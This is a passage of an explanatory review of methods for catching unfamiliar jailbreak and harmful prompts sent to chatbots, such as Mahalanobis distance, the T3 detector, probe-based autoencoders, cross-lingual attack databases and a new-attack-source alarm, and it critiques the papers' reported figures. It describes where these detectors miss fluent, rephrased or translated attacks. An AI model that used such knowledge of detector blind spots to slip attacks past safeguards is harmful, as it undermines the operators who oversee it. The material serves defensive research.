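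Replacing a frozen encoder with a newer one means embedding every stored prompt again and refitting the classifier. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that tiny changes to an encoder are enough to break a classifier. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments and added simulated noise to the embeddings. AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so someone monitoring confidence might not notice the failure.

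The noise was probably much larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They say it is about 2% of an embedding's length, which would rotate the embedding by about 1°. But their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 entries, which comes to 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, or 60% of the length, and rotates the embedding by about 31°. They also report that performance collapsed when they shifted every embedding by the same vector. Such a shift adds nearly the same amount to every score and should hardly affect AUROC, so there may be an error in the experiment.

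An owner who runs an open encoder can avoid surprises by keeping the same version until a replacement classifier is ready.

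## Can a detector notice a kind of attack it has no examples of?

Retraining and database updates usually start from at least one confirmed example of a new attack. Anomaly detection is meant to work without one. The owner describes what familiar prompts look like, and the detector flags any prompt too far from them. MTK and FrameShield already use a version of this by looking for prompts that differ from harmless ones.

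### Distance from the familiar

The simplest measure is the straight-line distance between a prompt's embedding and the average of the familiar ones. But embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and very odd in another. The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for this:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new embedding, μ is the average of the familiar embeddings, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

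Suppose embeddings have two entries. Across harmless prompts, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

Prompts at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the average. But D² is 4.4 for (2, 2) and 40 for (2, −2), whose entries differ from the average in opposite directions. If the harmless embeddings follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 11% of them have a D² above 4.4, and about two in a billion have a D² above 40.

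*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared straight-line distance with Mahalanobis distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The AUROC was 0.733 for straight-line distance and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A prompt written in Icelandic or containing a protein sequence may be far from most other prompts and still be harmless. A fluent attack, such as the request for a film script about cheating in an exam, may be close to the average prompt. Training on more harmless prompts can stop a detector from treating Icelandic as unusual, but it can't make the film script request stand out.

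In another test, Ganguly and colleagues measured how far harmful requests were from safe prompts in general collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests. Harmful requests were usually closer to the average of the safe prompts than harmless ones were, probably because the harmful requests are short, plain instructions, while the safe prompts vary much more.

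### Modelling only acceptable prompts

Ganguly and colleagues' own detector, T3, looks at a prompt's neighbours instead of its distance from one average. It embeds each prompt with three frozen encoders and takes four measurements with each:

1. T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its *k* nearest fellow reference prompts. It checks whether the new prompt is inside any of these balls.
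2. It counts how many of them contain the new prompt.
3. It draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach the *k* nearest *other prompts being tested*, and checks whether any reference prompt is inside.
4. It counts how many reference prompts are inside.

Each prompt therefore has twelve numbers. T3 learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of safe prompts, using either a mixture of bell curves or a one-class support vector machine. The latter draws a boundary around most of the safe examples. T3 never trains on harmful text.

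Ganguly and colleagues report false-alarm rates as "FPR@95", which they define as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The numbers don't seem to match this definition. The 15.77% reported for AdvBench equals 82 of its 520 harmful requests. In another test, the reported 4.35% equals 2 of 46 attacks, but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts gives that percentage. The figures are probably the share of attacks missed when the detector flags 5% of safe prompts, which is what the term usually means in anomaly detection. If so, the paper's claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives is about missed attacks instead.

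The table uses that reading and gives results for the mixture version.

| Harmful test set | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, T3 | T3, missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.73 | 0.99 | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 0.27 | 0.97 | 15.8% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.22 | 0.83 | 59.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.54 | 0.76 | 53.6% |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.76 | 67.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.73 | 78.5% |

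T3 is clearly better than the plain distance, but it misses most of the harmful requests in four of the six sets. Training on examples of harm still helps. On HarmBench, a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard had an AUROC of 0.89 and missed 36% of the harmful requests.

T3's scores may also overstate how well it would judge one prompt at a time, because its last two measurements depend on what else is in the test. If a test contains thousands of similar attacks, an attack's nearest neighbours are other attacks, so its ball is small and contains no reference prompts. In real traffic, where perhaps one prompt in a thousand is an attack, most of an attack's neighbours would be harmless and its ball would probably be larger. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two measurements, T3 missed between 21% and 35% of the harmful text on the four sets they tried, up from at most 1.6%.

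### Did T3 transfer to other subjects and languages?

T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 for prompts that broke rules about computer code or human resources, using only general safe prompts as a reference. The one-class version scored between 0.977 and 0.982 for toxic text in 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in every language.

These tests can't establish that, because the harmful prompts came from the specialised or multilingual sets while the safe ones came from the general collection. A detector that flagged every prompt about code would do very well on the code test, just as Akhi's detector caught encoded attacks by flagging anything encoded. A fair test needs harmless questions about code and harmless prompts in Japanese. The English score is about as high as the others, so T3 isn't just detecting foreign languages, but it may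 be responding to form and tone, which also differ between toxic text and helpful instructions.

The tests on actual jailbreaks have a similar problem. On WildGuardMix, T3 had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 and missed 24% to 38% of the prompts it should have flagged. But Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if its label was either "harmful" or "adversarial". A harmless request phrased as a jailbreak therefore counted as harmful, and flagging it raised the score.

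T3 missed only 2 of 46 attacks from HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. That is impressive, since these prompts are meant to look innocent. But all the safe prompts in that test came from the Dolly dataset, which doesn't resemble what real users write.

OR-Bench is a fairer comparison because its safe prompts also sound alarming. After training on 3,500 of them, T3 had an AUROC of 0.91 and missed 22% of 600 toxic prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. So the method can work reasonably well on a difficult subject if it is trained on safe prompts that sound alarming.

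The reference set also has to be clean. In one test, Ganguly and colleagues used people's preferred chatbot replies as the safe class and the rejected replies as the harmful one. Both classes contained a lot of profanity, and no method did much better than guessing.

### Ignoring differences that don't matter for safety

If most of what makes a prompt unusual is unrelated to safety, a detector could discard that part and look for anomalies only in the rest. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that accept images.

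The detector uses a linear probe on every layer, trained on 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs, none of them jailbreaks. It converts each new input into a short list of probabilities, one from each probe that is accurate enough. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, is trained on the lists from 320 safe inputs. It reconstructs unfamiliar lists badly, so the detector flags inputs whose lists have a large reconstruction error.

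The average AUROC was about 0.9999 for all three chatbots on five kinds of attack that were absent from training. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.48 when Liang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with raw hidden states. This fits the Mahalanobis results. An unusual pattern of *apparent harmfulness* was a very good sign of an attack, while being unusual in general was a poor one. The detector needs examples of harm, but not of jailbreaks.

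The near-perfect scores depend partly on which safe inputs are used in the test. With a different collection, average AUROC was still high, between 0.968 and 0.982, but the threshold probably transferred much worse. Liang and colleagues set it at 0.075 for the chatbot LLaVA. Safe inputs had an average reconstruction error of 0.0095 in the original collection and 0.107 in the second, which is above the threshold. The second collection's average was also above the threshold for the other two chatbots. Liang and colleagues didn't test attackers who try to manipulate the hidden states.

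### Recognising known attacks in other languages

A database of known attacks can also catch some prompts it has no examples of, if what makes them different from the stored attacks has little effect on their embeddings. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* tests this across languages. All the stored attacks are in English, and the multilingual encoder BGE-M3 should place a Russian translation of an attack close to the original.

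The researchers translated four test sets into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using two translation programs. They translated the harmless prompts as well, so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging foreign languages. The ranges below cover all six translations.

| Test set | AUROC, English | AUROC, translated | Caught at 1% FPR, English | Caught at 1% FPR, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
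| jayavibhav | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation lowered detection on safeguard only moderately, but a change in the kind of prompt lowered detection far more, even in English. The attacks in safeguard mostly follow standard templates, whereas Aegis covers many kinds of unsafe content. JailbreakBench and Aegis contain many harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak technique, so these results don't directly measure detection of new techniques. They do show that the embeddings of harmful prompts don't all lie near one another, as they would have to for a database of known attacks to catch unfamiliar ones.

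The choice of encoder matters more after translation. On jayavibhav, the multilingual encoders BGE-M3 and multilingual-e5-large caught about the same share of English attacks (25.6% and 24.4%). After one program translated the prompts into Chinese, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% and multilingual-e5-large caught 4.8%.

The low rate on jayavibhav is surprising, because that dataset also supplied the stored attacks. Its harmless prompts seem to resemble attacks too. At a looser threshold, the full database flagged 98.1% of the English attacks but also 80.1% of the harmless prompts. A random quarter of the database flagged 94.8% and 63.2%. Each stored attack gives harmless prompts another chance to match, so storing more attacks to cover new ones can also cause more false alarms.

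The researchers also report that, on jayavibhav, the filter reduced successful attacks on three chatbots by an average of 96.2%. That reduction is hard to reconcile with the filter catching about a quarter of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The test probably used a looser threshold, which would also have blocked many harmless prompts.

### Has a new source of attacks appeared?

Qian and colleagues use known attacks in the opposite way. Their test assumes that a series of prompts are all attacks, and asks whether any known source could have produced them. A source here is one attack method used against one chatbot. The test works as follows:

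1. Take the chatbot's hidden state for each prompt and compress it to at most 32 numbers.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance Sₖ from each known source k.
3. Turn the distance into a p-value by comparing it with nₖ calibration prompts from that source:

   pₖ = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (nₖ + 1)

4. Average −log pₖ over the last ten prompts. A high average is evidence against source k.
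5. Keep the lowest average, which belongs to the source that fits best.
6. Raise an alarm if this value is at or above a threshold τ after three prompts in a row.

Suppose a source has 99 calibration prompts and four of them are at least as far away as the new prompt. The p-value is 5/100 = 0.05, and the evidence against that source is −log 0.05 = 3.0. For prompts that come from a source, the evidence against it should average about 1. In the main experiment, τ was 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08.

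Suppose there are two known sources, GCG and PAIR. If the average evidence is 1.0 against GCG and 4.0 against PAIR, the test uses the lower average, 1.0, and raises no alarm, because the prompts fit GCG. If the averages are 3.1 and 4.2, the prompts fit neither source, and the test raises an alarm if this continues for three prompts. A switch from GCG to PAIR can cause a brief false alarm, because a window that contains prompts from both fits neither source. The old prompts stop affecting the decision after 12 new ones arrive.

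Qian and colleagues tested this on eleven sources and four chatbots, leaving out one source at a time. They set the alarm's threshold using only the known sources. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the left-out source halfway through. The alarm detected the switch in 45.8% of these streams. It raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and it raised a false alarm in 0.6% of streams that switched between known sources.

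A cumulative variant detected 64.8%. Instead of a ten-prompt window, it keeps a running total:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × (1 + λ(1 − 2pₜ))

Here pₜ is the highest p-value that any known source gives the prompt, after a small upward correction, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the total by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Weak evidence can therefore build up over hundreds of prompts, but so can chance fluctuations. In a separate test with fixed thresholds, the cumulative variant raised no false alarms in streams of 40 prompts, but it raised them in 14.8% of streams of 1,000, compared with 1.0% for the windowed variant. Anyone using a cumulative detector therefore has to set its threshold for the length of stream it will monitor.

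### Why some new attacks go unnoticed

For each left-out source, Qian and colleagues calculated a margin, Δ, equal to the average evidence against the best-fitting known source minus the threshold. Across the eleven sources, this margin had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate, and new attacks that resemble a known source usually go unnoticed.

The correlation is unsurprising, because the margin comes from the same p-values that trigger the alarm. It is still useful to an owner who wants to know which attacks the alarm will miss. Missing an attack that resembles a known one may matter less if the resemblance helps the ordinary detector catch it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

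Qian and colleagues also prove that, with K known sources and a window of W prompts, the chance of an alarm at a given moment, once the window contains only the new source, is at least

1 − 3K exp(−2WΔ² / b²)

where b is log(n + 1) for the largest calibration set. Suppose there are eight sources with 99 calibration prompts each, and Δ = 1. Guaranteeing a 90% chance would then take a window of about 58 prompts. With the ten-prompt window, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

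### Does the alarm help to block attacks?

In another test on recorded prompts, Qian and colleagues added the alarm to two existing detectors. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream, for example by sending it to a stricter review. The researchers assumed that escalation always prevents a harmful answer. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each system stopped.

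| Existing detector | Alone | With the windowed alarm | With the cumulative alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points can't be negative, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, because escalating more prompts can only stop more attacks. The gains therefore don't show whether the alarm chooses prompts better than chance. With MTK, the alarm stopped between 7 and 8 successful attacks per 100 extra escalations. MTK alone let through 1,047 successful attacks among the 29,200 prompts in these streams. If MTK flagged about 62% of those prompts, as it did in streams that switched between known sources, then escalating 100 of the remaining prompts at random would have stopped about 9 or 10 successful attacks. With Prompt Guard 2, the alarm stopped between 5 and 6 per 100, and the same estimate for random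 escalation is about 6. Escalating random prompts might therefore have worked just as well.

The alarm can still be useful, since its main purpose is to show that a new source has appeared, but the blocking results are only weak evidence for the alarm.

### A stream of attacks is not a crowd of users

Every stream in these experiments contained only attack prompts. The method can't pick out one new jailbreak among ordinary users' requests. Ordinary requests are probably also far from every known attack source, so a stream of them could look like a new source and set off the alarm.

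An owner would first need another detector to collect suspected attacks. But only about 8% of the flags on the imagined service were real attacks, so the alarm would mostly monitor harmless prompts. New attacks that this detector missed would never reach the alarm. Piet and colleagues' method of trying a suspicious wrapping on other requests avoids this problem, because it tests each prompt separately.

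Even real attacks may come from many people using different methods at once. When streams switched between known sources every five prompts, 61% of them triggered a false alarm. When runs of three prompts from an unseen source alternated with runs of three from known sources, the alarm detected only 8% of the unseen runs, compared with 45% for runs of twelve. The method is therefore better suited to a single account under suspicion, because one person is likely to try the same technique many times in a row.
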